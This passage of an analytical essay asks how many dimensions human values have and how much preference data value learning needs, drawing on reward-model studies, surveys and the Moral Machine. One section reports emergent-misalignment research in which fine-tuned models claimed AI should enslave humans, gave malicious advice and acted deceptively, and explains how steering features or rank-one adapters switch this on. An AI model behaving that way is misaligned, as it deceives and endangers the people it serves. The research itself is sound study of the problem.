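These results are compatible with many values of r. The researchers tried between 2 and 50 base rewards and kept the number that predicted best on validation data, but they don't report that number. For the Reddit data, r can't be more than 20, however people differ, because the rewards of 20 earlier workers have at most 20 independent dimensions.

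The paper also tests the method on simulated users whose rewards are mixtures of ten existing reward models, so r is at most ten. With nine comparisons from each newcomer, the method predicts 93% to 96% of their other choices, compared with 66% to 71% for real people, whose answers may be noisier or depend on things outside the model.

#### When the labels have few dimensions by design

Chen and colleagues report much higher accuracy with *PAL*, their method of describing people as mixtures of prototypes. With two prototypes and ten comparisons from each newcomer, it predicted 91.6% of newcomers' choices between Reddit summaries. However, the dataset was a variant that replaces the workers' own choices with labels based on summary length, with a majority who always prefer the longer summary and a minority who prefer the shorter, so the preferences have a single dimension by construction.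 The finding that 20 comparisons were enough to match the accuracy for existing users comes from the same experiment. *LoRe* reports that the same method, when run on the workers' real choices, was about 64% accurate for newcomers, even with 50 comparisons from each.

Chen and colleagues found that a model with just one prototype beat the previous best method on real choices between computer-generated pictures. They attribute this to how such datasets are collected rather than to a single shared taste in pictures. Annotators get strict instructions about what to look for, so they apply those instead of their own preferences, and a small fraction of annotators supplies a disproportionate share of the data.

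To check that their method could find differences in preferences, they added colour filters to the pictures and simulated one group that preferred red tones and another that preferred blue. When these preferences were most prominent, the method predicted 95.2% of choices, compared with 75.4% for a single shared reward. So the method can detect disagreement, but the original data seem to contain little of it.

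#### Thirteen features, but 32 dimensions

*Capturing Individual Human Preferences with Reward Features* (Barreto, Dumoulin and colleagues, 2025) provides a useful check on such estimates because the true number of dimensions was known. The experiment used simulated raters, each of whom either likes or dislikes each of 13 properties of an answer, such as its length or its number of adverbs. This gives 8,192 possible raters, whose rewards have a shared rank of 13. The learner was given only the raters' choices and had to learn suitable features from them.

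After 30 comparisons from a new rater, the learner predicted that rater's other choices well. Its accuracy barely fell as the raters' tastes became more varied, provided that it learned at least 32 features. The number of dimensions that predicts best can therefore be more than twice the number that people have, which here was 13. Perhaps the learned features were only rough versions of the real ones, so it took several to represent one property.

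With ten comparisons, accuracy was about 70%. Identifying one rater among 8,192 takes at least 13 yes-or-no answers, so ten can't completely determine a newcomer's tastes. The language models Gemini 1.5 Pro and GPT-4o did no better than chance with the same ten comparisons. Knowledge of what people approve of helped language models in Wynn and colleagues' morality game, but it is presumably of little use for predicting someone with an arbitrary dislike of adverbs.

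Barreto and colleagues also replaced the invented raters with eight or ten existing reward models, each trained on real people's preferences. They treated one model as the newcomer and the rest as earlier raters. With 50 comparisons, their method usually matched or clearly beat a single shared reward. But the reward models agreed so often that the researchers first removed every question on which two or fewer dissented. Each model reflects an average over many people, which removes much of the disagreement the experiment was meant to measure.

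### Why the counts may be too low

#### Opposite tastes cancel out

Suppose half the annotators give humour a weight of 1 and the other half a weight of −1. When two answers differ by one unit of humour and nothing else, 73% of the first group and 27% of the second choose the funnier one. Together they choose it half the time, as they would if nobody cared about humour. A reward model trained on everyone's choices will give humour a weight of zero, however many comparisons the data contains.

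Counts based on pooled comparisons, including those of Yao and colleagues and Movva and colleagues, can therefore miss anything on which people are evenly split. Barreto and colleagues found direct evidence of this problem in an experiment with invented raters. They trained a reward model without data on which rater had given which answer, then adjusted only its last layer to each new rater. The adjusted model did no better than the unadjusted one. The features learned from the pooled answers apparently didn't capture what distinguished one rater from another.

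#### The answers don't differ enough

Comparisons between answers can't show whether annotators care about something if the answers never differ on it, just as moral dilemmas that vary only the number and ages of the victims can't show whether people care about anything else. Movva and colleagues therefore distinguish the preferences a dataset can measure from the preferences its annotators express.

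Rare differences cause a milder form of the same problem. Suppose people give a feature a substantial weight of 1, but only one pair of answers in a hundred differs in it, by one unit. With 800 comparisons, only about eight provide information about this weight, and the estimate's typical error is about 0.8, so the learner can't reliably distinguish the weight from zero. With 3,200 comparisons, about 32 are informative and the error falls to about 0.4. The learner can then begin to detect the feature, even though its importance to people hasn't changed. This may be why some of the features in Yao and colleagues' experiment appeared only between 800 and 3,200 comparisons.

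The answers people compare in preference data often come from similar language models, which developers may already have trained to avoid offensive or dangerous answers. This training removes variation in qualities people care about a great deal. As the answers improve, the number of dimensions estimated from them could fall even if human values stay the same.

#### Instructions and artificial labels

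Chen and colleagues' explanation for the pictures applies to any dataset whose annotators follow a rubric. If the instructions tell annotators to judge helpfulness and harmlessness, an analysis that finds two dimensions has mostly recovered the instructions. PRISM offers some support. Its participants come from many countries and hold their own conversations, and a personal reward predicts their choices much better than a shared one. But PRISM differs from the picture data in many other ways, and people may agree more about pictures than about conversations.

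Labels from language models raise a similar concern. One model that labels answers for everyone acts much like a single annotator, so its choices can't show how people differ. In Luo and colleagues' data, the components would be almost the same with any labels, but the GPT labels do affect the trained head used as the standard of comparison.

#### Noise, and too few people

Weak dimensions are the first to be lost in noisy answers, since it takes hundreds of comparisons to tell a 55% preference from chance. A researcher who adds dimensions only as long as predictions improve will stop too early, because the error in estimating each weak dimension's weight outweighs the error that including it removes. The number of dimensions chosen this way therefore depends on the amount of data as well as on people's values, just as the number of features kept under an ℓ₁ penalty depends on the amount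 of data.

More comparisons from the same annotators can't make up for having too few annotators. Barreto and colleagues prove a bound on how far a reward model's average error on the collected data may lie from its error in the whole population. For N raters who answer n comparisons each, the bound is

(1/(3N)) · (g + √(g² + 18gN(W/n + B)))

where g is ln(2/δ), W is how much the error varies from one comparison to the next for a typical person, and B is how much people's average errors differ. As n grows, W/n disappears but B remains. Suppose errors lie between 0 and 1, with W = 0.05, B = 0.01 and 95% confidence. Twenty raters with unlimited comparisons then give a bound of 0.15, while 1,500 raters with four comparisons each give 0.011. By this standard, PRISM is a much better source of evidence about a population than the Reddit summaries, even though each Reddit worker labelled about 4,000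 pairs on average.

For a fixed total number of comparisons, the bound is smallest when every comparison comes from a new person. This design works well for estimating an average error, but it makes the shared rank impossible to estimate. If everyone answers one question, researchers learn only what share of people prefers each answer. To find out whether people who like humour also tend to like informal language, they need people who each answer at least two questions.

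Having many people judge the same pair of answers helps separate noise from disagreement, but only if some of them judge it more than once. Suppose 60 out of 100 people prefer the first answer. Perhaps 60 of them always prefer it and 40 never do, or all 100 are unsure and each picks it 60% of the time. If the researcher asks everyone again after they have forgotten their earlier choice, all 100 will repeat it in the first case, but only about 52 will in the second. A shared dimension could explain the difference between people in the first case, but people don't differ in the second, so a model that includes such a dimension would be fitting noise.

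## Evidence from inside language models

A language model trained on a large share of what people have written presumably contains some representation of their values, and researchers can inspect that representation without asking anyone to compare options. If the model needs only a few numbers to represent good and bad, the values it learned from people may also have few dimensions.

As a language model processes text, each layer produces a list of numbers, called *activations*, for every word or piece of a word. In a small model, each list might contain 2,048 numbers. A *direction* in that model is a fixed list of 2,048 weights, and the weighted sum of the activations gives the model's position along it. Researchers can *steer* a model by adding a multiple of a direction to its activations while it runs. If this turns helpful answers into malicious ones, the direction must be related to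 the difference between them.

### Four components in a small Llama

Zarncke's post quotes a result from *Alignment is Localized* (Chaudhury, 2025) that four components with about 15% of the variance reproduce nearly the whole effect of preference training. Chaudhury compared two versions of Llama-3.2-1B, a Meta model with about a billion parameters and 16 layers. Meta trained the base version only to predict text, and trained the other version further to follow instructions. The data were 80 pairs of answers from a dataset by the AI company Anthropic, in which people had marked the more helpful or harmless answer.

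For each pair, Chaudhury subtracted the model's log probability for the rejected answer from its log probability for the preferred one. He then replaced the activations of one layer in the base model with those of the tuned model (*activation patching*) and measured the change in this margin. The margin grew most when he patched the middle layers. At layer 9, he also tried patching in only the part of the tuned activations captured by their four largest components. The average effect was 161.6, compared with 160.3 for the whole layer.

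How surprising this is depends on how much of the layer's variance the four components capture, and the paper gives two conflicting figures. The figure is about 15% in the text, but the table of results lists a variance ratio of 0.986. If the table is right, the reduced patch is almost the same as the full one, so their effects should be similar.

The four components also come from the tuned model's activations, not from the difference between the tuned model and the base model. They capture whatever varies most as the model reads text, which could be the topic or the position in the sentence. The test therefore can't show that preference training changed the model in only four dimensions. Extracting the components from the difference between the two models would have been more informative.

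Two other results fit poorly with the claim that alignment sits in the middle layers. Patching the base model's activations into the tuned model changed very little, but it should have removed most of the alignment if the tuned model depended on those layers. Chaudhury also used an ℓ₁ penalty to find the layers where the distance between the two models predicts the effect of patching. Only layer 8 kept a nonzero coefficient, and it was negative (−0.18), so a larger change there went with a smaller gain. Distances at neighbouring layers are probably strongly correlated, so the penalty may have kept one layer and dropped the others almost by chance.

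It isn't clear what kind of training the experiment examines, since the text describes supervised fine-tuning but a figure is labelled DPO. Chaudhury acknowledges that the experiment covers one pair of models and a small part of one dataset. The experiment adds very little support for the low-dimensional hypothesis.

### One fault that spreads

*Emergent misalignment* gives better evidence. In 2025, Betley and colleagues trained language models to write insecure code without telling the user about the flaws. On questions unrelated to code, the models then claimed that AI should enslave humans, gave malicious advice and acted deceptively, according to the abstract, which thezvi quotes in *On Emergent Misalignment*. Qureshi, introducing an interview with Owain Evans, who led the team, mentions a model that invited Hitler's cabinet to a historical dinner party. The effect did not appear when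 the user in the training examples had asked for insecure code, so the code alone isn't enough to cause it.

Training on bad code affected the models' politics and advice as well as their code, which suggests that they represent many kinds of bad behaviour together. The comment under Zarncke's post about internal directions for good and evil was based on this evidence. The commenter also hoped for "emergent alignment", in which training a model to behave well in several ways makes it behave well in many others.

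Researchers usually find the direction by subtracting one average activation from another. *Do Emergent Misalignment Models Share a Circuit?* (2026) uses 50 prompts, each with an aligned and a misaligned answer. It averages the activations over each answer, subtracts the aligned average from the misaligned one, and averages the 50 differences to get one direction per layer.

Very small changes to a model can produce the effect. Training a *low-rank adapter* changes a model's tables of weights along only a few directions. A table of 2,048 by 2,048 weights has about 4.2 million entries, but an adapter of rank one adjusts it with only 4,096 numbers, which describe one direction to read from and one to write to. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026) cites two 2025 studies in which a single rank-one adapter was enough. In slides from 2025, Anna Soligo, who co-wrote one of those studies, describes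 experiments on models with between half a billion and 32 billion parameters.

Models with different training also seem to change in similar ways. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) reports earlier findings that separately trained models converge on nearly the same direction, and that different narrow tasks change overlapping sets of weights. It then extracts the relevant directions from a model not yet trained to misbehave, which makes it less likely that the harmful training created them. It also compares them with the same number of random directions, an important check because random directions did surprisingly well in two of the experiments on reward models.

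*Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025) identifies a "toxic persona" feature that is especially effective at switching the misbehaviour on and off. In *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features* (2026), Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues used sparse autoencoders to look for such features in four models. Steering a single feature caused a well-behaved model to give misaligned answers up to 62% of the time, and steering could also return a misaligned model almost to its original rate of misaligned answers. They also searched a million web documents from a pretraining collection for text that activates these features, and found recurring stories about villains, domination and harmful agency.

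#### How much a single direction proves

Subtracting one average from another always gives a single direction, no matter how many ways the answers differ. Suppose misaligned answers are crueller, more deceptive and more power-hungry than aligned ones, and the model represents these traits along three separate directions. The difference would then point partly along each of them, and adding it would make the model worse in all three ways, as a single direction for evil would. The difference may also include style or subject, as *Do Emergent Misalignment Models Share a Circuit?* warns about its own directions.

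The convergence between models is more informative, because training on insecure code and training on bad medical advice could have produced different mixtures of bad behavior. But Vetter and colleagues found that training amplifies several features, including ones for sarcasm, deception and manipulation, which suggests that the model represents more than one kind of badness.

Harmful training also damages some of a model's answers more than others, whereas a single dial should move them all in a predictable way. In *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) could partly predict how badly a model would answer particular questions from its activations on them before the harmful training. The model's existing structure therefore matters for where the misbehaviour appears, as well as for whether it spreads at all.

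*Emergent Misalignment Is Easy, Narrow Misalignment Is Hard* suggests why misbehaviour spreads beyond the task a model was trained on. Models can learn to misbehave only on the narrow task, but general misbehaviour is a more stable and efficient solution. Presumably, a model that already has a direction for malice can move along it with one small change, while misbehaving only in code also requires it to recognise when not to. Experts in a pre-registered survey failed to predict the effect, so nobody's intuitions about what training on good examples will do deserve much trust.

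*Why does training on insecure code make models broadly misaligned?*, a study on FAR.AI's website, varied the rank of the adapter. The higher the rank, the better the models learned to write insecure code, but misalignment was highest at intermediate ranks and low at the lowest ones. So one direction can be enough to cause broad misbehaviour, but training on insecure code doesn't always cause it through so few directions.

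The percentages also depend on how researchers count misaligned answers. The FAR.AI study counted an answer as misaligned if it scored below 30 for alignment and above 50 for coherence. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* cites a 2026 finding that using different judges or thresholds on the same answers substantially changes the measured rate. *An Emergent Mirage* (2026) calls the effect much more brittle than earlier work implied, because seemingly minor properties of the training data changed it a great deal. It also found only limited evidence of stable signs of misalignment inside the models. A fault learned in one area can clearly spread to many others in a model, but researchers haven't agreed on a single direction that explains it.

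### What the elephant objection leaves standing

Even a perfectly clean direction for good and evil would not make goodness simple. A commenter on *Value Learning Needs a Low-Dimensional Bottleneck* made this point by comparing it with a direction for "elephant". A single 16-bit number gives a position along that direction, but the direction itself takes 2,048 such numbers, or about four kilobytes. An alien who received all of these numbers would still know nothing about elephants without the rest of the model.

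The commenter who had cited emergent misalignment then revised the account, proposing that the direction projects the model's concept of goodness onto a scale, while the concept itself lies in the weights that the direction activates. The commenter wanted to measure what fraction of a model's weights deals with goodness, which would be a better estimate of the concept's description length than the number of directions. It would be hard to separate those weights from the rest, though, because judging whether a lie is cruel takes knowledge about people that the model also uses for many other purposes.

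Another participant asked whether ethics would still be hard to explain to an alien if its advice were nearly the same as that of some version of decision theory plus the tastes of a particular community. Some of the difficulty would then lie in describing the tastes, which could take a long time even though the theory might be short. Someone then agreed that each dimension can have a long description, but not an arbitrarily long one. By the end of the exchange, nobody was defending the inference that something represented by one direction has a short description.

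The number of dimensions isn't a reliable count of concepts either. *Lucius Bushnaq's Shortform* gives the example of a model with a thousand features for different animals, all in a space of only fifty dimensions. A thousand directions can't all be at right angles in that space, but they can differ enough for the model to tell a few animals apart at a time, and most texts mention only a few. Similarly, four components of a model's activations could hold many more than four moral considerations.

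### Pointing at what the model already knows

The objection doesn't affect another argument, which matters more for the number of examples. A learner that already has the concept of an elephant needs very few hints to work out which animal someone means. Similarly, if pretraining supplies the features on which human values depend, people only have to show a machine which of those features they care about.

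The hope that this might happen without much effort is called *alignment by default*. It could be right even if human values are complex, as long as they add little complexity to a system that has already learned about the world. In terms of learning theory, values would have a shorter description in the features a model learns during pretraining than in raw data, so the model would need fewer examples to learn them.

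The counting argument from pairwise comparisons shows how much difference this could make. Suppose a model has a million features, and a person's values are a weighted sum of ten of them. Identifying the ten features takes about 178 bits, and specifying all ten weights to one part in 100 takes another 66.

| What the learner already has | What people must still supply | Reliable comparisons, at least |
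|---|---|---|
| Nothing | Yudkowsky's 1,000-byte specification | 8,000 |
| A million features | which ten matter, and their weights | 244 |
| The right ten features | their weights | 67 |
| The right direction for good and evil | which end is good | 1 |

These are minimum numbers of comparisons, and real answers are noisy. If every question were as close as the cautious driver's 60% choice, which takes about 34 answers per bit, the 244 comparisons would become about 8,300, which is still feasible. The features could take gigabytes to write down, but the person answering the questions doesn't have to supply them.

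Zarncke suggests that if human values have few dimensions, that might explain why *constitutional AI*, which trains a model with feedback based on a written list of principles, works better than expected. Pretraining explains it at least as well. A page or two of principles can contain far more information than a few hundred comparisons, since a thousand words of English take up about 48,000 bits as plain text. But a model can use the principles only if it has learned from pretraining what words like "honest" and "harmful" mean, however many dimensions human values have.

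The LessWrong user beren similarly argues in a comment that language models already understand human values well, as people express them in language, so training doesn't have to specify these values from scratch. The values "merely have to be given primacy". Training would have to specify a truly alien morality from scratch, because it doesn't appear in human writing. This would explain why language models did well in Wynn and colleagues' morality game but badly at predicting raters with arbitrary tastes.

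#### How few examples are enough

Tests that reverse emergent misalignment seem to show that pointing a model to behaviour it has already learned takes little data. *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* reports that training on small amounts of harmless data was enough to restore a misaligned model's good behaviour, even when the data was unrelated to alignment. Such data can't contain much information about human values, so the model must have drawn that behaviour from what it had already learned.

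But the model was recovering good behavior it had shown before, which is easier than learning it for the first time. The harmless examples may only have undone a small recent change. To find out how much data it takes to point a model at human values in the first place, an experimenter would have to start with one that had only been pretrained.

Even the recovery may have been slower than it looked. In *An Emergent Mirage*, a handful of good examples also seemed to erase the misalignment almost at once, but most of this effect depended on the length of the answers in the training data. After the researchers equalized the lengths without changing the meaning, models could go through repeated cycles of misalignment and realignment. A learner that gets only a few examples may learn any property that distinguishes them, and length is easy to detect.

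### When the model's concept differs from ours

Picking out a feature with only a few examples is useful only if the model has the right feature. A model almost certainly has features for things people care about, such as cars, trees and other people, but it is less certain to have one for what people value about them. It may instead have a feature for what people praise in writing, or for what a decent character in a story would do.

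These concepts agree nearly all the time. Suppose the model's concept gives the same answer as the person's own values in 99% of ordinary comparisons. In 244 comparisons, they would differ only two or three times. If the person also answers one question in ten carelessly, there will be about 24 careless answers, give or take five, so nobody would notice two or three more differences, and the learner would appear to have succeeded. A powerful system that then searched for the highest-scoring situations might find them in the remaining 1%, much as the taxi program found its highest scores where the brakes no longer worked.

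The stories that Vetter and colleagues found raise a more specific concern. If a model has learned what evil is partly from villains, its representation of evil may depend on how villains talk. A navigation assistant that politely recommends an icy mountain road sounds nothing like a villain, so a direction based on villainy might not detect the danger.

Extra comparisons can correct the model's concept if some other mixture of its features fits the person's values better. Otherwise they only lead to the closest mixture available. A model trained only on texts from before 1900 would surely have a direction for good and evil, but it would get many questions about women's rights wrong by today's standards. Some of these mistakes would be easy to correct, because people were already arguing about women's suffrage. Values that nobody had yet put into words would be harder to learn.

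A model can also have the right concept and act against it. The features that Vetter and colleagues steered work in both directions, and a short course of training on insecure code is enough to make a model behave badly. If it takes only one bit to pick the good end, as in the last row of the table, getting that bit wrong picks the bad end. *What about the experimental result suggesting good behaviors correlate?*, a page on If Anyone Builds It, the companion website to a book by Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, accepts that good behaviours may spread together as bad ones do, but calls this only minor good news. It expects the benefit to come from relatively weak systems, before AI becomes dangerously capable.

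One way to reduce the risk is to ask about cases that fit one concept but not a similar one. Polite but harmful advice fits "harmful" but not "sounds like a villain", and a rude warning about ice does the reverse. If there are 1,000 candidate concepts and each reliable answer rules out half of those that remain, ten answers are enough to identify the right one. But if the right concept isn't among the 1,000, the answers can't identify it, and the learner will settle on a wrong one unless some question exposes the difference.

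## Evidence from surveys and studies of moral judgement

Language models learn what people value from what they write, whereas psychologists and political scientists ask people directly. For decades, these researchers have used the answers to count the dimensions of human values, and their counts include two, five, six, seven, ten and nineteen. Most of these counts come from one statistical method, so their implications for value learning depend on what that method measures.

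### How factor analysis counts

*Factor analysis* is a method for finding a few hidden quantities, called factors, that would explain why people's answers to different questions are correlated. Suppose drivers rate how much they agree that they leave plenty of room, obey speed limits and brake early, and the three pairs of answers correlate at 0.56, 0.48 and 0.42. A single factor, which we might call caution, explains all three correlations if it correlates with the answers at 0.8, 0.7 and 0.6. These figures are called *loadings*, and the correlation between two answers is then the product of their loadings (0.8 × 0.7 = 0.56, for example). The square of a loading is the share of an answer's variance that the factor explains. Caution therefore explains 64%, 49% and 36% of the variance in the three answers, or about half overall.

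Factor analysis sets the other half aside. That half contains careless answers, but also anything that only one question measures. For example, some drivers may brake early because their children get carsick. No other question is about carsickness, so the method treats it as noise, however much those drivers care about it. If the survey had two more questions about carsick children, carsickness would become a factor. The number of factors therefore depends partly on how many questions the survey asks about each subject.

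### A circle that researchers can cut anywhere

The psychologist Shalom Schwartz proposed ten basic values, which *A New Empirical Approach to Intercultural Comparisons of Value Preferences* lists as conformity, tradition, security, power, achievement, hedonism, stimulation, self-direction, universalism and benevolence. The values form a circle in which neighbouring values express similar motives and opposite values conflict. According to *Values and Behavior Among Minorities in Southwest China*, one of the circle's two axes contrasts openness to change with conservation, and the other contrasts self-enhancement with self-transcendence.

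*Comparing results of an exact vs. an approximate (Bayesian) measurement invariance test* explains that Schwartz's theory treats the circle of values as continuous, so researchers can divide it into as many values as they like. The ten values are therefore one way to divide the circle, not a finding about how many values people have. A later version of the theory divides the same circle into nineteen narrower values.

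The circle's two axes seem closer to a real count of the dimensions in people's values. Researchers often test the circle with multidimensional scaling, which draws a map on which values with similar ratings lie close together. *Turkish teachers' values with rational and non-rational truth and teacher emotions*, for example, used it to see where values about truth fall. Such a map shows whether the values appear in the predicted order, but not how much of the variation in people's ratings the two axes explain.

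That share could be small. Suppose ten values are evenly spaced around the circle and a person's position on the two axes explains 30% of the variation in each rating. Neighbouring values would then correlate at about 0.24 and opposite ones at −0.30. The map would be a neat circle, even though 70% of the variation had nothing to do with the axes. If the axes explained everything, which the theory doesn't claim, neighbours would correlate at 0.81 and two numbers would be enough to predict all ten of a person's ratings.

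Tests have supported the circle fairly well. Researchers have tested the nineteen-value version in more than 19 samples from different countries, and *Values, intercultural sensitivity, and uncertainty management* reports that the circular structure appears in many societies, though comparing values between cultures remains difficult.

### Two axes for countries

The best-known small set of value dimensions comes from the World Values Survey and the European Values Study, which use the same questions in many countries. *Changing Mass Priorities* (Inglehart and Welzel, 2010) places countries on two axes. One runs from traditional values, such as religion, national pride and obedience, to secular-rational values. The other runs from survival values, such as order and economic security, to self-expression values, such as tolerance and participation.

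The axes come from a factor analysis of 43 societies surveyed around 1990. *Exploring the Unknown* (2005) reports that they accounted for over half of the variance between countries in more than 20 variables. The same two axes appeared in the surveys of 1995–1998, which added 23 countries, and in those of 2000–2001. Countries' positions are also stable from one wave of surveys to the next, with correlations of 0.92 on the first axis and 0.95 on the second.

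The share of variance that the two axes explain depends on the questions. For a shorter list of ten indicators, it is more than 70%. *Human Values and Modernization* also criticises the choice of questions, doubting that national pride belongs with religion or that happiness is a value at all. But Inglehart and Oyserman (2004) argue that individualism, which other researchers measure separately, follows the same dimension as self-expression, and they link it to one of Schwartz's dimensions for comparing cultures. This makes it less likely that the self-expression axis exists only because of the questions Inglehart chose.

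The World Values Survey's *WVS Cultural Map* (2023) goes much further and claims that human belief systems "boil down to" these two dimensions. But the analysis used country averages, and averaging removes most of what distinguishes one person from another. Suppose each answer in a ten-question survey reflects a personal taste, unrelated to the person's other tastes, with a variance of 1, and a national habit that affects all ten answers, with a variance of 0.1. The national habit then explains only 9% of the variation between people. In averages over 1,000 people per country, the variance from personal tastes shrinks to 0.001, so the same habit explains 99% of the variation between countries. A researcher looking only at the averages would find one dimension, even though eleven separate factors shape individuals' answers.

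Inglehart and Welzel accept that a relationship between country averages need not hold between individuals. They defend the averages by pointing out that countries differ far more than people within a country do. Across countries, the share of people who say that God is very important in their lives ranges from 3% to 98%, and nationality predicts the attitudes on the map better than income, education, region or sex. But they measured these differences along axes selected because countries differ on them. On other questions, most of the disagreement may be between people in the same country. *Moral foundations theory and its implications for the World Values Survey community* warns against treating a country as a single culture, since progressives and conservatives in the same country give very different weights to loyalty, authority and purity.

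A learner could use the map to make a first guess about someone's values from their nationality, but not to work out how many numbers it would take to describe that person's values.

### How many moral foundations?

Moral foundations theory holds that individuals' moral judgements everywhere rest on a few intuitive concerns, originally care, fairness, loyalty, authority and purity. The Moral Foundations Questionnaire measures these with 30 questions, and a shorter form uses 20.

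Researchers who analyse the answers disagree about how many dimensions there are. Zakharin and Bates (2021), in *Remapping the foundations of morality*, studied 11,496 people and found that no earlier model fitted well, including the five-factor one. Their own model has seven foundations, because loyalty to clan and loyalty to country turned out to be separate factors, as did purity and sanctity. The model also has two broader factors above the seven, one for protecting individuals and one for binding groups together, and a general factor that may only reflect a tendency to agree with statements. A British study favoured just two factors, compassion and traditionalism.

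The number of dimensions found can change with the questionnaire, even when the same people answer. In *Moral Foundations Questionnaire and Moral Foundations Sacredness Scale*, 1,496 Dutch students filled in two questionnaires designed around the same five foundations. Five factors fitted the answers to one questionnaire but were too many for the other, where the scores for purity and fairness were nearly interchangeable.

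Results across cultures are also mixed. *The five-factor model of the moral foundations theory is stable* reports that the five factors hold in 30 societies. But *Understanding and assessing personality across cultures*, a January 2026 review, finds little evidence for them outside Western societies and describes a 27-country study in which the five-factor model failed to converge.

#### Thirty-six questions out of 116

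The developers responded with a new questionnaire. In *Morality Beyond the WEIRD*, Atari, Haidt and colleagues split fairness into equality (equal shares) and proportionality (rewards that match contributions), then tested the resulting six foundations on 3,902 people in 19 countries. The split seems justified, since the two scores correlate at only 0.21 on average. The correlation ranges from about zero in Belgium to 0.47 in the United Arab Emirates, so concerns that are separate in one country may partly merge in another.

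But the number of foundations is largely a result of how the questionnaire was designed. Atari and colleagues began with 116 statements they had written to fit the six foundations. Over several rounds, they dropped statements that didn't fit well with the others for the same foundation, and later also dropped those that fit a different foundation as well, until they had six statements for each. A moral concern that nobody wrote a statement about could not appear in the results, and one that didn't fit the scheme was likely to be dropped. The good fit of the final model shows that people's answers can be grouped under six foundations, but it doesn't rule out others.

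Even the 36 statements that were kept don't fit their intended foundations perfectly. A statement that a sports team's strength comes from its members' loyalty to each other has a loading of 0.10 on loyalty and 0.36 on authority. Across all the statements, the squared loadings suggest that the intended foundation explains only about a third of the variation in answers, though this is a rough calculation that ignores the overlap between foundations. For the statement "I feel good when I see cheaters get caught and punished", all six foundations together can explain at most 40% of the variation, however strongly they correlate. Some of the rest is noise, but some may be a specific wish to see cheaters punished, which a learner would have to know about to predict how someone would vote on a jury.

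A model that requires the same structure in every country scores 0.896 on an index of fit where 1 is perfect. This is below the usual target of 0.95, though two other indices are acceptable. Five of the foundations pass a test of whether scores are comparable between countries. Purity fails because people with the same overall concern for purity answer some of the questions differently depending on where they live.

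Independent researchers are still testing the new questionnaire. *Inspecting the factors of individualizing and binding moral value orientation* (Wild, Fobi and Möhring, 2025) examined the structure of answers from 1,049 trainee teachers in Ghana. *Validation of the moral foundations questionnaire-2 (MFQ-2) in Germany* (Musa, Müller and Hopp, 2026) sets out a registered plan to test it on about 1,200 people.

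### Predicting what a self-driving car should do

Questionnaires summarise what people say about their values in general, but a value learner has to predict particular judgements. The Moral Machine, an online experiment, collected about 40 million of these from over 200 countries. Participants decided what a self-driving car should do when it can't avoid killing somebody.

In *Scaling up Psychology via Scientific Regret Minimization*, Agrawal, Peterson and Griffiths (2019) used the 15.2 million decisions in which an empty car must hit one of two groups of pedestrians. Each pedestrian is one of twenty kinds of character, such as a girl, a male executive or a dog. In the basic model, each kind has a value, a group is worth the sum of its members' values, and the Bradley–Terry formula gives the probability of saving a group. Two further weights represent a reluctance to swerve and a penalty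 for pedestrians who cross illegally.

Agrawal and colleagues compared such models with a neural network that could combine the same information in any way. They tested each model on dilemmas that were not in its training data.

| Model | Weights | Decisions predicted correctly |
|---|---|---|
| Swerving and illegal crossing only | 2 | 63.0% |
| Values of the twenty characters only | 20 | 71.9% |
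| Both | 22 | 75.6% |
| Both, plus six contrasts between the groups | 28 | 76.0% |
| Final model | 211, some redundant | 76.8% |
| Neural network | over 3,000 | 76.8% |
| Majority answer to each dilemma | none | 80.4% |

The last row is the upper limit for models that ignore who is deciding, since the best they can do is give the majority's answer. It is slightly too high because the majority answers come from the same decisions they are used to predict.

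The model with 22 weights uses only a few features but achieves 96% of the neural network's improvement over tossing a coin. Using almost ten times as many weights adds only 1.2 percentage points.

#### What the 22 weights missed

To improve the simple model, Agrawal and colleagues looked for dilemmas where its predictions differed from the neural network's rather than from the raw data, because the raw data can be misleading even when many people have answered. In one dilemma, 99.4% of 649 people apparently chose to kill four humans instead of a dog and three cats. In 44 similar dilemmas, at most 25.5% chose to kill the humans, so the 99.4% figure was probably an error. The neural network, which had learned from all the dilemmas, predicted that 17% would choose to kill the humans in that dilemma.

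The model's predictions differed most from people's choices when a human was crossing illegally in the car's path and an animal was crossing legally in the other lane. In the model, the penalties for swerving and for breaking the law together outweighed the difference in value between the human and the animal. It predicted that 70% of people would choose to kill the human in one such dilemma, but only 30% of 2,541 people did. People seemed to follow a separate rule that humans come before animals, whatever the traffic signals show. The model also lacked a rule favouring the young over the old.

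These were two of six contrasts that the Moral Machine's designers built into the dilemmas without telling the participants. Adding all six raised accuracy by 0.4 percentage points. So a model without such a feature can be almost as accurate on average and still run over people to spare dogs, which is the same danger as in the taxi example.

Later rounds showed exceptions to the rules. For example, people protected criminals much less than other humans when the alternative was an animal. In a follow-up experiment, they saved a criminal over a dog 9 to 24 percentage points less often than they saved a homeless man, an old man or another adult man over a dog.

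Another exception shows why a weighted sum can fail. In a weighted sum, adding the same woman to both groups should change nothing, because her value cancels out. But when the car was heading for a girl crossing illegally, people saved her over an old woman 66% of the time, and only 53% of the time when each had an adult woman beside her. Agrawal and colleagues suggest that people excuse children for breaking the law when the children are alone, but not when an adult is with them. The follow-up experiment doesn't clearly confirm this, because its published table shows differences in the opposite direction, perhaps because the column labels were switched.

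#### How much data it took

The simple models predicted about as well with small samples as with large ones. The neural network did poorly with small samples and overtook the simple models only when it had a lot of data. Giving the network the six contrasts as inputs helped it with smaller samples but made almost no difference with larger ones, presumably because it had already learned them from the data. As in Abbeel and Ng's grid world, supplying the right features reduced the number of examples needed.

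The contrasts are hard to work out because they depend on every character in the scenario. For example, "humans against animals" applies only if one group contains no animals and the other contains only animals, so it combines the counts of all twenty characters. Agrawal and colleagues also tried an automatic search that started from 1,562 features, including combinations of two or three of the original features. It kept 181 and reached 75.8%, slightly less than the model with 28 weights.

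Even detecting the improvement from 75.6% to 76.0% accuracy at the usual 95% confidence level would take nearly 90,000 decisions per model if the two models were tested on separate samples. It would take fewer if both models were tested on the same dilemmas. Rare but important features would be easier to find by looking at the dilemmas where they matter than by tracking average accuracy.

### What the counts say about k and r

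The Moral Machine comes closest to measuring k, the number of features that matter, but it pools participants' answers, so its k describes only a kind of average person. Specifying 22 weights with 100 possible values each takes at least 147 bits. Participants usually answered thirteen dilemmas, which provide at most thirteen bits, so one participant's answers alone can't determine that participant's weights. Even for the pooled answers, there is no clear point at which to stop adding features. Twenty-two are enough for 75.6% accuracy, but the final model uses many more. All of them describe pedestrians in front of a car.

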